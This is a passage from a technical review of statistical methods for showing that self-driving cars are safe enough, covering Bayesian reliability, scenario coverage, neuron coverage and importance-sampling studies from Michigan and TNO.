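For a car with a target of one death in ten billion miles, the final decline matters only over billions of miles, so it has little effect on a test of a few hundred million. But the suspicion of clustering can matter much earlier, because miles without failure do not remove it. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, software passes 100,000 tests without failure. If the tests are independent, the assessor can be 99% confident that the failure probability is below 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. If the assessor gives clustering a prior probability of just 0.35%, that limit rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times as high.

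Assuming independence does not always make the result seriously optimistic. Salako and Zhao found that the two calculations give similar answers when the suspicion that outcomes are linked is weak enough compared with the other evidence. The final decline in confidence also does not occur for a system that might be free of faults, such as a simple reactor shutdown system, because perfect software explains an endless clean record just as well as perfectly linked outcomes do. Salako and Zhao do not expect learned driving software to be free of faults.

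A few failures can even help build confidence in the long run. If outcomes were perfectly linked, a test would produce only successes or only failures, so a mixture shows that they are not. Confidence can then approach certainty after enough further success, but the failures greatly increase the distance required.

This suggests that the variety of miles in a road test matters as well as their number. Driving in many places and conditions makes it harder to attribute a clean record to one easy route. But variety does not help if the same monitoring system misses the same kind of failure everywhere.

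### New software and new surroundings

Kalra and Paddock's formula also assumes that F stays constant. Some miles can still be more dangerous than others, because F can be the average over dry motorways and icy junctions if testers draw miles at random from the operational profile. But that average changes when a company adds freeways or winter weather, and it may change with every retraining. Butler and Finelli noted that a rate that varies over time makes the problem even harder, since testers then have to estimate it separately for each period.

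Taken strictly, the assumption requires a company to restart its mile count at zero after every update. Zhao and colleagues offer a less drastic method, in which the assessor states how confident they are that the new version is no more dangerous than the old one. The method combines this belief with the miles driven by both versions. The same calculation works for a move from one city to another.

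In one example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, all the old miles count and the new version needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% certain, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own. At 80%, it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed with no earlier miles to count.

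That last figure is higher, despite the extra evidence, because the assessor starts with a weaker belief about the new version. The assessor began with 90% confidence that the old version met its engineering target, but believes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. An assessor with good independent reasons to trust the new version could use them directly and might need fewer miles.

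*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) adds the missing belief for a change of surroundings. In one example, a fleet with evidence from autumn and winter will now operate on the same roads in spring and summer. The assessor states a prior confidence for each period and a confidence that the new period is no more dangerous. The assessor can support the latter by comparing how often safety-relevant situations occur in each period, but must know which situations are relevant. A comparison that counted rain and ice but left out roadworks would miss a change that proved important for Waymo.

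For a software update, the confidence has to come from another source, such as regression tests. The school bus case shows how hard it is to justify 99% confidence. An assessor who had looked only at the accuracy of the new predictions might have been very confident that Waymo's August release was no worse than the previous one.

### Confidence bootstrapping

If a developer cannot prove safety before release, it can release a few cars first and add more as evidence accumulates. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini formalized this approach in 2022 as "confidence bootstrapping". *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how the assessor calculates a conservative lower limit for the probability of completing the next stretch of operation without failure, rather than checking whether the failure rate is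 below a limit. If the probability is high enough, the cars drive that stretch. Success supports a longer stretch or a larger fleet, so the company exposes fewer people while it knows little about the risk.

Littlewood and Strigini's formula shows why safety is easier to predict over shorter distances. For an observer with no prior opinion, a fleet that has driven 10 million miles without a death has a probability of 10/11, or about 91%, of driving another million without one. The probability for another 10 million is 50%. Bootstrapping uses conservative limits instead of this formula but relies on the same effect.

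The least favourable prior for predicting future operation without failure differs from the one for setting a limit on the failure rate. Each is the most cautious choice for its own question, but Zhao and colleagues show that using the wrong one gives overly optimistic results. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the correct prior for these predictions, including for cases in which failures have already occurred.

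Staged release keeps the early risk small by making the first stages short, but the first passengers and the people around them still travel when the evidence is weakest. The argument for staged release also depends on the later stages resembling the earlier ones. A company that uses a clean record on city streets to justify a larger fleet on freeways has changed the driving environment as well as the number of cars. If it updates the software between stages, it needs an additional argument that the new version is no worse.

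### Failures of unknown type

A correct count of failures can still leave out important information about what kind of failures they were. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper considers an onboard monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can raise a false alarm by intervening in a safe manoeuvre, or miss a danger by allowing an unsafe one. Some logs record which error occurred, while others record only that the monitor was wrong.

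In their example, the missing detail matters only after a failure, when it can make an enormous difference. Suppose the assessor's evidence supports a minimum for the total failure rate but not for each type of failure. A good monitor's rare errors could then all be false alarms. The least favourable prior places all its confidence in the monitor on that possibility, which a single missed danger in the log rules out. The guaranteed confidence then falls to zero, and no number of later successes can restore it. An assessor who sees only "one failure" would calculate that a finite number of successes is enough.

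This extreme result depends on the assessor knowing very little beforehand. If evidence from similar monitors shows that both types of failure always have some small probability, recovery becomes possible, but it can still take far longer than the estimate from the coarse log. In one case it requires about 10¹³ further correct decisions, roughly a thousand times the number calculated without the failure types.

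Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest confidence that results. This keeps the assessment conservative when nobody can recover the missing labels, though it may make the claim too weak to be useful. Better records would avoid this problem but can be hard to obtain. If a monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking before they can call it a false alarm. The paper counts single decisions by one component and does not convert its figures into crashes or deaths per mile.

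## Scenario coverage: what a completed test set leaves unknown

Developers need hundreds of millions of miles of driving to gather convincing evidence from the road, so they also test scenarios that they choose themselves, mostly in simulation. A company can finish such a test set in days and report that its car passed all 10,000 planned scenarios. In their 2025 paper on scenario-based testing, Zhao and colleagues ask when testers can stop, how much risk remains after the last test, whether chosen scenarios always improve safety more than ordinary miles do, and how a simulator's fidelity (its resemblance to real driving) affects the estimate of risk.

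They treat the remaining risk as the central problem. Testers should stop once the risk is acceptable, so they need to estimate it, and the simulator's errors affect any estimate made from simulation. In an invented example, 17 of 500 road scenarios end in a near miss (3.4%), compared with 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The tester wants 95% confidence that the two estimates agree to within two percentage points, but the data support only 83%. Even a perfect simulator would not answer the other questions, because those are about which scenarios testers choose and what they infer from the results.

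### Combinations and bins

In the logical scenario of a car cutting in, the gap ranges from 5 to 40 metres and the speed difference from 0 to 10 metres per second. Both parameters are continuous, so there are infinitely many concrete scenarios. Testers therefore divide each range into intervals, called bins, and count a combination of bins as covered once they have run a test inside it. Bins of 1 metre and 1 metre per second give 35 × 10 = 350 combinations.

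Other parameters matter too. Thirty bins for the car's own speed raise the number to 10,500, and ten for the duration of the lane change raise it to 105,000. With five kinds of weather, four light conditions and six types of vehicle, the total for this single logical scenario is 12.6 million. If each simulated run takes ten seconds, one computer needs about four years. A thousand computers could do it in a day and a half, but every further parameter with ten bins multiplies the work by ten.

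Testers can reduce the number of combinations by using larger bins, but this also changes the coverage percentage. Suppose a tester has run 100 cut-ins, well spread across the ranges of gap and speed difference, with no two in the same 1-metre combination.

| Bin size | Combinations | Coverage from the same 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m and 2 m/s | 35 | 100% |
| 1 m and 1 m/s | 350 | 29% |
| 0.5 m and 0.5 m/s | 1,400 | 7% |

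The car and the tests are the same in every row. A coverage percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the bin sizes, and there is no standard bin size. Betschinske and colleagues also searched the literature for a percentage at which coverage counts as sufficient and found none.

Large bins are reasonable if the car behaves similarly throughout each one. A passed test at a gap of 9 metres and a speed difference of 3 metres per second then represents every gap from 5 to 10 metres and every speed difference from 2 to 4 metres per second. Braking distance changes smoothly with speed, but a learned component can change its label abruptly, as the network did with the man carrying plywood. Betschinske and colleagues cite work by Mori and colleagues showing that behaviour is not smooth in general, and they know of no method that guarantees it. *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment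 of Automated Vehicles* (Weissensteiner and Stettinger, 2024) points out that Mori's experiments concern only perception. This offers little reassurance about learned driving systems, because perception is typically where they use learned components.

Testers also need to know whether their list of logical scenarios is complete. ODD coverage compares a collection of scenarios with the conditions in the ODD, such as its road types and weather. Hauer and colleagues instead estimate the probability that recorded driving has missed a type of scenario that occurs with a given frequency. If trips are independent, a type that occurs on one trip in 1,000 has a 5% chance of being absent from 3,000 recorded trips. If there are 100 such types, about five will be missing on average, and testers cannot tell from the recordings which ones. More data helps only if the cars collect it in the conditions where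 the missing types occur, so more recordings from dry months will not cover scenarios with snow.

### Why full coverage gives no failure rate

Suppose a test set fills every bin. Coverage is then 100%, but the failure rate also depends on how often each situation occurs on the road. Zhao and colleagues split θ, the probability of failure per scenario, into contributions from each logical scenario:

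θ = Σ θᵢ · Opᵢ

Here Opᵢ is the probability that a scenario drawn from real driving belongs to logical scenario i, and θᵢ is the probability that the car fails in it. The following invented figures show the effect of these weights.

| Logical scenario | Probability of failure (θᵢ) | Share of driving in the city | Share after adding freeways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 0.01% | 90% | 90% |
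| Another car cuts in | 0.1% | 9.9% | 9% |
| Cones close the lane | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |

If the testers ran equally many tests of each kind, the car would fail in about 3.4% of them. Weighted by the city's operational profile, the failure rate is 0.029%. After the company adds freeways, closed lanes become ten times as common and the rate rises to 0.118%, about four times as high, although the software and the test results are the same. The coverage percentage would be the same in all three calculations.

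Weighting the logical scenarios is not enough if the tests within them are unrepresentative. For example, a tester who runs only the tightest cut-ins will overestimate θᵢ for cut-ins as a whole, unless the calculation corrects for how the tests were chosen, as rare-event sampling does.

A car can pass every test and still have a high failure rate. If a tester drew 350 cut-ins at random from the operational profile and the car passed them all, the failure-free calculation would give 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 0.86% of cut-ins. This is a weak result, because a car at that limit would fail about once in every 117 cut-ins. Passing one test in each of the 350 combinations does not support even this limit without further information, because the most common combination received the same single test as the rarest.

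Weissensteiner and Stettinger try to connect coverage with real traffic by estimating from recorded vehicle movements how often parameter values occur. They propose acceptance criteria that include both the covered share of the parameter space and the uncertainty from dividing it into bins. They argue for using coverage as safety evidence partly because crash statistics come too late for the release decision. The method is promising for parameters that recordings capture well, but they demonstrate it on two logical scenarios, and an entire ODD contains far more. Zhao and colleagues note that new roads and roadworks change the operational profile, so the frequency estimates can also become outdated.

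### Chosen scenarios or random miles

Chosen scenarios could still be better than ordinary driving for finding faults, even where they do not measure risk. To compare the two, Zhao and colleagues adapt a model that Frankl, Hamlet, Littlewood and Strigini published for conventional software in 1998. In the model, the car has a single fault, which makes it fail in a fraction q of the scenarios it meets on the road. If any test triggers the fault, engineers repair it completely without causing a new one; otherwise, the failure rate remains q.

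The model treats mile-based testing as t scenarios drawn at random from the operational profile. All of them miss the fault with probability (1 − q)ᵗ, so the expected failure rate after testing is

q(1 − q)ᵗ

In scenario-based testing, the tester runs tᵢ tests in logical scenario i, each of which has a probability dᵢ of triggering the fault. The expected failure rate is then

q · ∏ (1 − dᵢ)^tᵢ

where the product runs over all logical scenarios.

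A fault, such as an error in recognising pedestrians, may be spread evenly over all logical scenarios. Chosen tests then work better than random driving only if each is more likely to trigger the fault than a random moment of traffic, that is, if the detection rate d is greater than q. Testers usually expect this because they choose difficult situations, but what is difficult for a human driver may not be difficult for the software. For example, a set of tests with abrupt cut-ins could trigger a pedestrian recognition error less often than an ordinary drive past a bus stop.

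A fault may also lie entirely inside one logical scenario. Zhao and colleagues assume that the tester divides the scenario-based tests equally among n logical scenarios, and that a scenario-based test and a mile-based test are equally likely to trigger the fault when run in the faulty scenario. Scenario-based testing is then better at finding the fault if the faulty scenario makes up much less than 1/n of real driving, and mile-based testing is better if it makes up much more.

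The paper gives no numbers for these conditions, so the values below are invented. The fault causes one failure in 10,000 scenarios, and the tester has a list of 100 logical scenarios and can run 10,000 tests.

| Share of driving in the faulty scenario | Tests there, random miles (average) | Tests there, equal division | Chance of missing the fault, random miles | Chance of missing the fault, equal division |
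|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 37% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 37% | 37% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 37% | 90% |

The chance for random miles stays at 37% because q does not change. Equal division does extremely well when the faulty scenario is rare, since it gives that scenario ten times as many tests as traffic would. When the scenario is common, equal division spends 99% of the budget elsewhere. (The paper's example ends with a sentence that names the wrong winner for this last case, but its formulas agree with the table.)

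The model shows that chosen scenarios are not always better, but its conditions are narrower than real practice. Few testers would divide their budget equally, and a tester who suspects a problem with closed lanes can run thousands of variations. The model also compares equal numbers of tests, although 10,000 simulated scenarios cost much less than 10,000 encounters on the road. It assumes that repairs are perfect, which favours whichever method finds the fault first. Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes after the repair of June 2026, so finding a failure doesn't guarantee that its cause is fixed.

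### Adams's 5,000-year bugs

The number of faults a test team finds can be a misleading measure of its work, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Adams found bugs in IBM's software that each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing 60 of them prevents an average of 0.012 failures per year of operation. Repairing a single bug that causes a failure about once in five years prevents 0.2, nearly 17 times as many.

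Tests that search for unusual combinations of parameters may find many faults that rarely cause failures. Random driving finds frequent faults sooner, because a fault's chance of appearing in the test is proportional to its contribution to the failure rate. Repairing a few frequent faults can therefore reduce risk more than repairing many rare ones.

The comparison counts all failures equally, which is questionable for a car. At the average speed of 25 mph that Kalra and Paddock assumed, the human fatality rate is about one death in 420 years of continuous driving. Twelve faults that each appear once in 5,000 years of driving would match that rate if every appearance killed someone. Before leaving a rare fault unrepaired, a developer needs to know how severe it is as well as how rare. The size of the fleet matters too, because 5,000 cars driving day and night would encounter each such fault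 about once a year.

### Ways of reducing road tests

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten approaches that might shorten road tests. They measured each against a baseline, the road distance that ISO 21448's method requires to show that an automatic emergency braking system rarely brakes without cause. They rated the approaches on four criteria:

- whether testers can calculate the saving,
- whether the approach threatens the validity of the result,
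- whether it still lacks data, proofs or methods that it needs in practice,
- whether it works without access to the system's internals.

They describe the ratings as subjective.

| Approach | How it could save distance | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Break down the acceptance criterion | Allow for hazardous behaviour that causes no harm | The probabilities may depend on the system |
| Break down the hazardous behaviour | Measure a frequent precursor, and how often it leads to the behaviour | Data from older systems may not apply |
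| Use redundancy | Test independent channels separately | The channels may fail together |
| Lower the required certainty | Accept less confidence | The claim becomes weaker |
| Test sequentially | Decide as the results arrive | The guarantees depend on strict assumptions |
| Use Bayesian statistics | Include earlier knowledge | No standard method exists for doing so |
| Choose high-yield routes | Drive where failures are likely | No published method corrects for the choice |
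| Analyse extreme values | Infer rare failures from near-failures | The result depends on the measure of nearness |
| Replay old recordings | Adapt existing data to new sensors | No published method validates the adaptation |
| Test scenarios | Replace miles with chosen situations | No accepted coverage thresholds exist |

ISO's braking example treats every unnecessary braking as if it caused a collision. If, hypothetically, only one in ten did, the system could brake unnecessarily ten times as often at the same risk, and the test would need a tenth of the distance. Lowering the required confidence also shortens the test, but only by accepting weaker evidence. ISO's example uses 67% confidence, and by the standard's formula, 99% would require about four times the distance.

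In sequential testing, the tester compares after each result how well two hypotheses explain the data, for instance that the system is barely acceptable and that it is clearly better. The test stops when the evidence favours one of them strongly enough. Its main advantage over the fixed-distance test is that a failure does not force the tester to start again. Betschinske and colleagues warn that the choice of hypotheses is critical. In one published proposal, both hypotheses describe systems no better than the acceptance limit, which shortens the test but removes the guarantee that a system worse than the limit will rarely pass.

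Extreme value analysis estimates how often collisions happen from near misses, which are much more common. Åsljung and colleagues applied it to recordings of ordinary driving, using measures of how close the cars came to colliding. Their estimates agreed with traffic statistics and required much less driving than a standard test, but varied considerably with the measure chosen. Near misses may also be a poor guide to collisions caused by a learned component, because a car could keep a comfortable distance from every pedestrian it recognises and then hit one it does not recognise, without any near misses beforehand.

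Betschinske and colleagues judge that none of the ten approaches fully replaces road tests. They expect scenario-based testing to shape the future of the field but doubt that it can be enough on its own, partly because testers need road data to learn which scenarios exist and whether a test set covers them. A subsidiary of the car-parts maker Continental funded the review and employs some of its authors. The conclusion runs against the funder's interest, since a supplier would benefit from shorter road tests.

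### Coverage inside a neural network

Scenario coverage describes the situations outside the car. Researchers have also tried to measure how much of a network's internals a test set exercises. Branch coverage cannot measure this, because a network runs nearly the same sequence of program steps for every image. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that for most of the systems it tested, one random input executed 100% of the code.

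Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage instead. A neuron is a small calculating unit in a network, and its output influences later neurons. It counts as covered if at least one test raises its output above a chosen threshold. The single input that executed all the code covered less than 10% of the neurons.

DeepXplore alters an existing image step by step to activate neurons that earlier tests had not activated and to make several networks with the same task disagree. A disagreement suggests that at least one network is wrong, so nobody has to label the image first. In one example, a steering network correctly steered left on the original image but steered right, towards a guardrail, after the program darkened the image slightly. The program found thousands of errors in 15 networks, and its images reached on average 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random images.

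This established that the program could find errors, but not that coverage was the reason. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) summarises 19 later empirical studies of coverage methods. In 2019, Li and colleagues found no significant correlation between coverage based on neuron outputs and the error rate on natural images. They concluded that high-coverage tests succeeded mainly because the programs generating them had altered the images to fool the network. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached a similar result for robustness, a network's ability to keep its answer when the input changes slightly. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several coverage measures on the same sets of tests and found that coverage is also a poor indicator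 of how many faults a test set detects.

Critics quoted in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) suggest that neuron coverage measures are too coarse for adversarial inputs and too fine for natural errors. A tiny deliberate change can fool a network without activating any new neuron, while two harmless photographs of the same street may activate different neurons.

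Some of the evidence is positive. Guo and colleagues report better results for surprise coverage, which compares a network's internal response to a test image with its responses to the training data. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that tests covering more "critical pathways" through a network also failed more often, in every network examined. However, that method is designed to locate the parts of a network linked to failures, so a correlation with failures is less surprising than for a general measure of coverage.

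Researchers have since turned to debating what a coverage measure should be. Neural Coverage, published in 2023, measures how widely neuron outputs vary, and how they vary together, instead of counting neurons above a threshold. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests can lower this measure. If a neuron outputs +10 and −10 in two tests, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the tester has only added information.

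The method's developers keep the score from falling by ignoring tests that do not raise it, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. The score also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to determine when to stop.

Kim and colleagues distinguish coverage from the ability to reveal faults. Thousands of ordinary tests may exercise much of a network yet expose fewer errors than a few extreme tests that exercise little of it. They recommend judging coverage measures by how well the measures respond to real or deliberately inserted faults, but no comprehensive collection of real faults exists yet. Guo and colleagues add that researchers developed most measures for older types of network and have hardly tried them on newer designs such as vision transformers. Recording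 the activity of a very large network also takes a lot of computing resources. As of 2026, this research gives no basis for using a neuron coverage percentage to decide that a car is safe enough.

### Coverage as a check for omissions

Low coverage is easier to interpret than high coverage. An empty bin means that nobody has tested that combination, regardless of the operational profile or statistical method. If a company lists pedestrians by where they cross and finds no test away from a marked crossing, it has found an omission before driving any miles. A list for school buses could include cars that have already stopped and must decide when to start moving again, which is when many of Waymo's cars failed in 2025.

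Even an incomplete list is useful because it makes the testers' assumptions visible, so a road worker or bus driver can point out what is missing. Engineers can then decide whether an empty bin is impossible, outside the ODD or worth testing. They can do this without knowing its exact probability, but they need a rough estimate to set priorities.

A fixed test set also helps engineers compare software versions. Weissensteiner and Stettinger contrast it with a search for critical scenarios, in which a program looks for situations that make a particular system fail. Such searches are valuable during development, but the situations they find depend on the system under test, and an update may remove old weak points and create new ones. Engineers can run a test set that covers the parameter space independently of any one version on both the old and new versions, and any test that only the new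 version fails is a regression.

Tests inside the network can also help here. Kim and colleagues altered a set of test images so that a network came closer to changing its answers without actually changing them. They then made 101 faulty versions of the network and checked how many each test set exposed. The altered images exposed 46 and the originals 44. The difference is too small to show that altered images are better, but they clearly had some use, and Kim and colleagues expect regressions after retraining to appear near the points where a network's answer changes.

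Coverage-driven tests may also find defects that other methods leave in place. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that coverage-driven tests uncover fewer defects than gradient-based methods, which calculate the change to an image that will most effectively mislead the network. But retraining a network on images from the gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven tests had found, so developers have a reason to use both if they can.

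Coverage loses much of this value when it becomes a target. A team that must reach 95% can do so by testing the empty bins or by merging them with full ones. A company that sets such a target should define the bins before testing begins and have someone outside the test team approve any later change.

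## Estimating rare crashes in simulation: the Michigan and TNO studies

Testers can use importance sampling to estimate a crash rate, which they cannot get from a coverage percentage. They run dangerous situations far more often than these occur in traffic, then correct for this by weighting each result by how likely the situation was in real traffic. Researchers at the University of Michigan and at TNO, a Dutch research institute, have built testing methods on importance sampling. Their risk estimates can be wrong even when the calculations are correct, because they count simulated crashes.

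### Importance sampling with three outcomes

Suppose a simulated car repeatedly drives alongside another vehicle, which can do one of three things. All the numbers are invented.

| Other vehicle | Probability in traffic | Share of tests | Weight | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 98.9% | 40% | 2.47 | 0 |
| Cuts in with plenty of room | 1% | 10% | 0.1 | 0 |
| Cuts in tightly | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 10% |

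The true crash rate is 0.1% × 10%, or one crash in 10,000 encounters. A tester who draws 1,000 encounters from ordinary traffic will see about one tight cut-in and has a 90% chance of seeing no crash. With the shares in the table, the same number of tests contains about 500 tight cut-ins and 50 crashes. Counting each crash equally would give a rate of 50 in 1,000, which is far too high, so the tester multiplies each crash by a weight, which is the encounter type's probability in traffic divided by its share of the tests. The estimate is then 50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate.

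In the notation used earlier for the failure rate θ, the general formula is

θ ≈ (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) · Op(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here a failure is a crash, n is the number of tests, and q is the distribution from which the tester draws them. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, as long as q gives some probability to every situation in which a crash can happen. It can also take far fewer tests to reach a given precision. In the example, drawing encounters from ordinary traffic would take more than 500 times as many.

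### Traffic trained to be dangerous

Real traffic has far more than three outcomes. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) describes a highway simulation in which every vehicle chooses one of 33 manoeuvres ten times a second: a lane change to either side or one of 31 accelerations. The weight of a test is the product of the weights of all these choices. If the testers altered every vehicle's behaviour at every step, hundreds of factors would multiply, and the weights would vary too widely for the estimate to be useful.

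The Michigan researchers therefore alter as little as possible. A traffic model built from recordings of human driving gives the natural probability of each manoeuvre. At dangerous moments, a separate calculation identifies the vehicle that could most plausibly cause a crash within about a second, and the manoeuvre that would do it. The researchers change the probabilities for that vehicle only. If it would naturally cut in with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and they raise this to 1 in 2, the weight of any test in which it cuts in is multiplied by 0.0002. The other vehicles' manoeuvres don't affect the weight, because their probabilities stay natural.

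*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, an earlier paper from the group, used hand-made rules to set how often the dangerous manoeuvre occurred. Feng and colleagues replaced these rules with a neural network, which sets the probability between 0.1% and 99.9%. They trained it by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for each crash that grew with the crash's weight. A crash has a large weight when the test traffic produces it too rarely, and it makes the estimate jump when it happens. The penalty therefore pushes the network to produce such crashes more often, with smaller weights.

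Training on all the simulated driving failed because nearly all of it was uneventful and contained no information about crashes. The solution, which the word "dense" in the paper's title refers to, was to discard every step at which no manoeuvre could noticeably change the chance of a crash and join up the remaining steps. In a simpler experiment, where the network only had to cause as many crashes as possible, this removed 99.3% of the steps. The network then learned the task, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

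A network that controls the traffic generating its own training data can reduce its penalty during training by steering traffic away from crashes that are hard to evaluate. Feng and colleagues found that test traffic trained this way underestimated the crash rate. They avoided the problem by collecting the training data under a fixed rule that gave the dangerous manoeuvre a 1% probability.

### The crash rates and the speed-up

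In the basic experiment, a simulated driving model drove 400 metres along a two-lane highway in each test. It crashed in about one in 6 million tests in natural traffic (1.58 × 10⁻⁷) and about one in 310 in the trained traffic (3.21 × 10⁻³). After weighting, the two estimates agreed within their precision.

Feng and colleagues compared the two methods by counting the tests each needed before the 90% confidence interval extended no more than 30% to either side of the estimate. Ordinary sampling needs about 30 crashes to reach that precision, which takes 190 million tests. The trained traffic needed 91,000 tests, about 2,100 times fewer. Crashes were 20,000 times more frequent in the trained traffic, but the speed-up was only a tenth of that because the crashes had unequal weights. About 290 of them provided as much information as 30 crashes in natural traffic.

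| Experiment | Tests in natural traffic | Tests in trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated highway, two lanes, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated highway, three lanes, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

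The real car was a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source ADS. It drove on empty test tracks, including Mcity, the university's artificial town, while a computer simulated the other vehicles around it. The paper's headline range of 10³ to 10⁵ includes these track tests, but the upper end depends on a simplified traffic model. The researchers used it because the car would have had to drive around 10,000 laps with the realistic one. The car received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so the tests covered its decisions, steering and braking, but not its ability to recognise what was around it.

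Feng and colleagues define "unbiased" as having the same expected result as their simulation of natural traffic. They checked this by running 234 million ordinary simulated tests, which would contain about 37 crashes at the measured rate. This checks the weights thoroughly, but both results come from the same simulator.

### The Michigan follow-up of 2026

In October 2026, several of the same researchers proposed a two-stage safety assessment that an outside body could run without access to a system's internals (Liu, Wang and colleagues, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*). The ADS first has to show basic skills in chosen scenarios, much as in a driving test. It then drives whole trips through simulated traffic that importance sampling makes more dangerous.

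Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied both stages to Autoware.Universe, a newer version of the software. It passed the tests for 6 of 14 skills. It never hit a pedestrian at a marked crossing, but hit the pedestrian in 79% of the runs in which they crossed elsewhere. Uber's software also had trouble with people crossing away from a marked crossing, but its labels for them were unstable as well. In the Michigan simulation, Autoware received the exact position of every object, so poor recognition cannot explain the collisions.

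In about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity, Autoware's estimated crash rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or one crash every 330 miles. The average for human drivers in Michigan is 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, about a thousand times lower. The laps also exposed a fault that nobody had written a scenario for. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a certain position, Autoware planned a new path and then stayed stuck. The developers fixed this after the researchers reported it. In another case, the software stopped in the middle of a junction on a green light because it didn't account for traffic lights when predicting other cars' movements, so it expected a car facing a red light to keep coming.

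Importance sampling was hardly necessary for measuring a rate this high. At one crash per 330 miles, ordinary simulated driving would produce thirty crashes in about 10,000 miles, compared with 10 million miles for a car as safe as a human driver. The experiment shows that the assessment can find serious weaknesses in a complete planning system, but not yet how well the method measures a system that rarely crashes, such as a commercial robotaxi.

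The two Michigan studies also have very different results for Autoware. The 2023 study's figure of 21 million natural laps for Mcity implies about 1.4 crashes per million laps, while the 2026 study found about 3,000 crashes per million miles. The software version, the route and the traffic model had all changed, so it is unclear from these figures which change mattered most. The difference suggests that a simulated crash rate means little without a description of the simulated traffic.

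Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) stay closer to recorded driving. In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, they select test cases from a very large study of everyday driving so that the selection both resembles real traffic and includes the high-risk cases.

### TNO's calculation from recorded scenarios

TNO doesn't simulate whole trips. It divides driving into scenario types and calculates a risk for each. De Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios*, start by counting in recorded data how often each type occurs per hour. They then simulate the system over the range of parameter values and multiply:

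crashes per hour = scenarios per hour × probability of a crash per scenario

To estimate injuries or deaths, the calculation also includes the probability that each simulated crash causes one, given its impact speed. Op den Camp, de Gelder and Broos explain in *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment* that adding up the risks of the scenario types gives an upper limit for the total risk, since some scenarios may belong to two types. The list of types has to cover the whole ODD.

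The case study uses 63 hours of data from 20 drivers, who each drove the same 50-kilometre route six times. The recordings contain 1,300 cases of a vehicle ahead braking, 297 cut-ins and 291 approaches to a slower vehicle. The study tests a simple adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed using a short formula and is neither a full ADS nor a learned component.

Real traffic varies more than the 297 recorded cut-ins. The researchers therefore place a small bell-shaped curve over the parameter values of each recording and add the curves together, so that values close to the recorded ones also receive some probability. They simulate 10,000 scenarios drawn from this distribution and select the 200 with the shortest time to collision, which is the time until the two vehicles would touch if neither changed speed. They then build a new distribution around those 200, simulate another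 10,000 scenarios drawn from it, and weight the results as in the formula above.

*How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?* (De Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) reports the following results, which assume that no human driver intervenes.

| Scenario type | Occurrences per hour | Probability of a crash | Crashes per hour | Standard deviation of crashes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
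| Vehicle ahead brakes | 20.6 | 0.73% | 0.151 | 0.033 |
| Cut-in | 4.71 | 0.19% | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Approach to a slower vehicle | 4.62 | 0.92% | 0.043 | 0.024 |

Together, these amount to about one crash every five hours. De Gelder and Op den Camp acknowledge that this rate would probably be unacceptable. They chose the controller because it is easy to understand and quick to simulate, so the figures illustrate the calculation and are not evidence about modern driving systems.

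The 2021 paper ran the same scenarios with a simulated human driver as a backup and calculated the risk of moderate or worse injuries. Cut-ins became the most dangerous scenario, at 1.75 × 10⁻⁵ injuries per hour, because the driver could hardly ever react in time. Approaches to slower vehicles became almost harmless because the driver nearly always took over. Halving the car's maximum braking, as a slippery road might do, made injuries about 50 times as likely when the vehicle ahead braked. To include this effect in a total risk estimate, the researchers would also need to know how often roads are that slippery.

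### How certain the TNO estimate is

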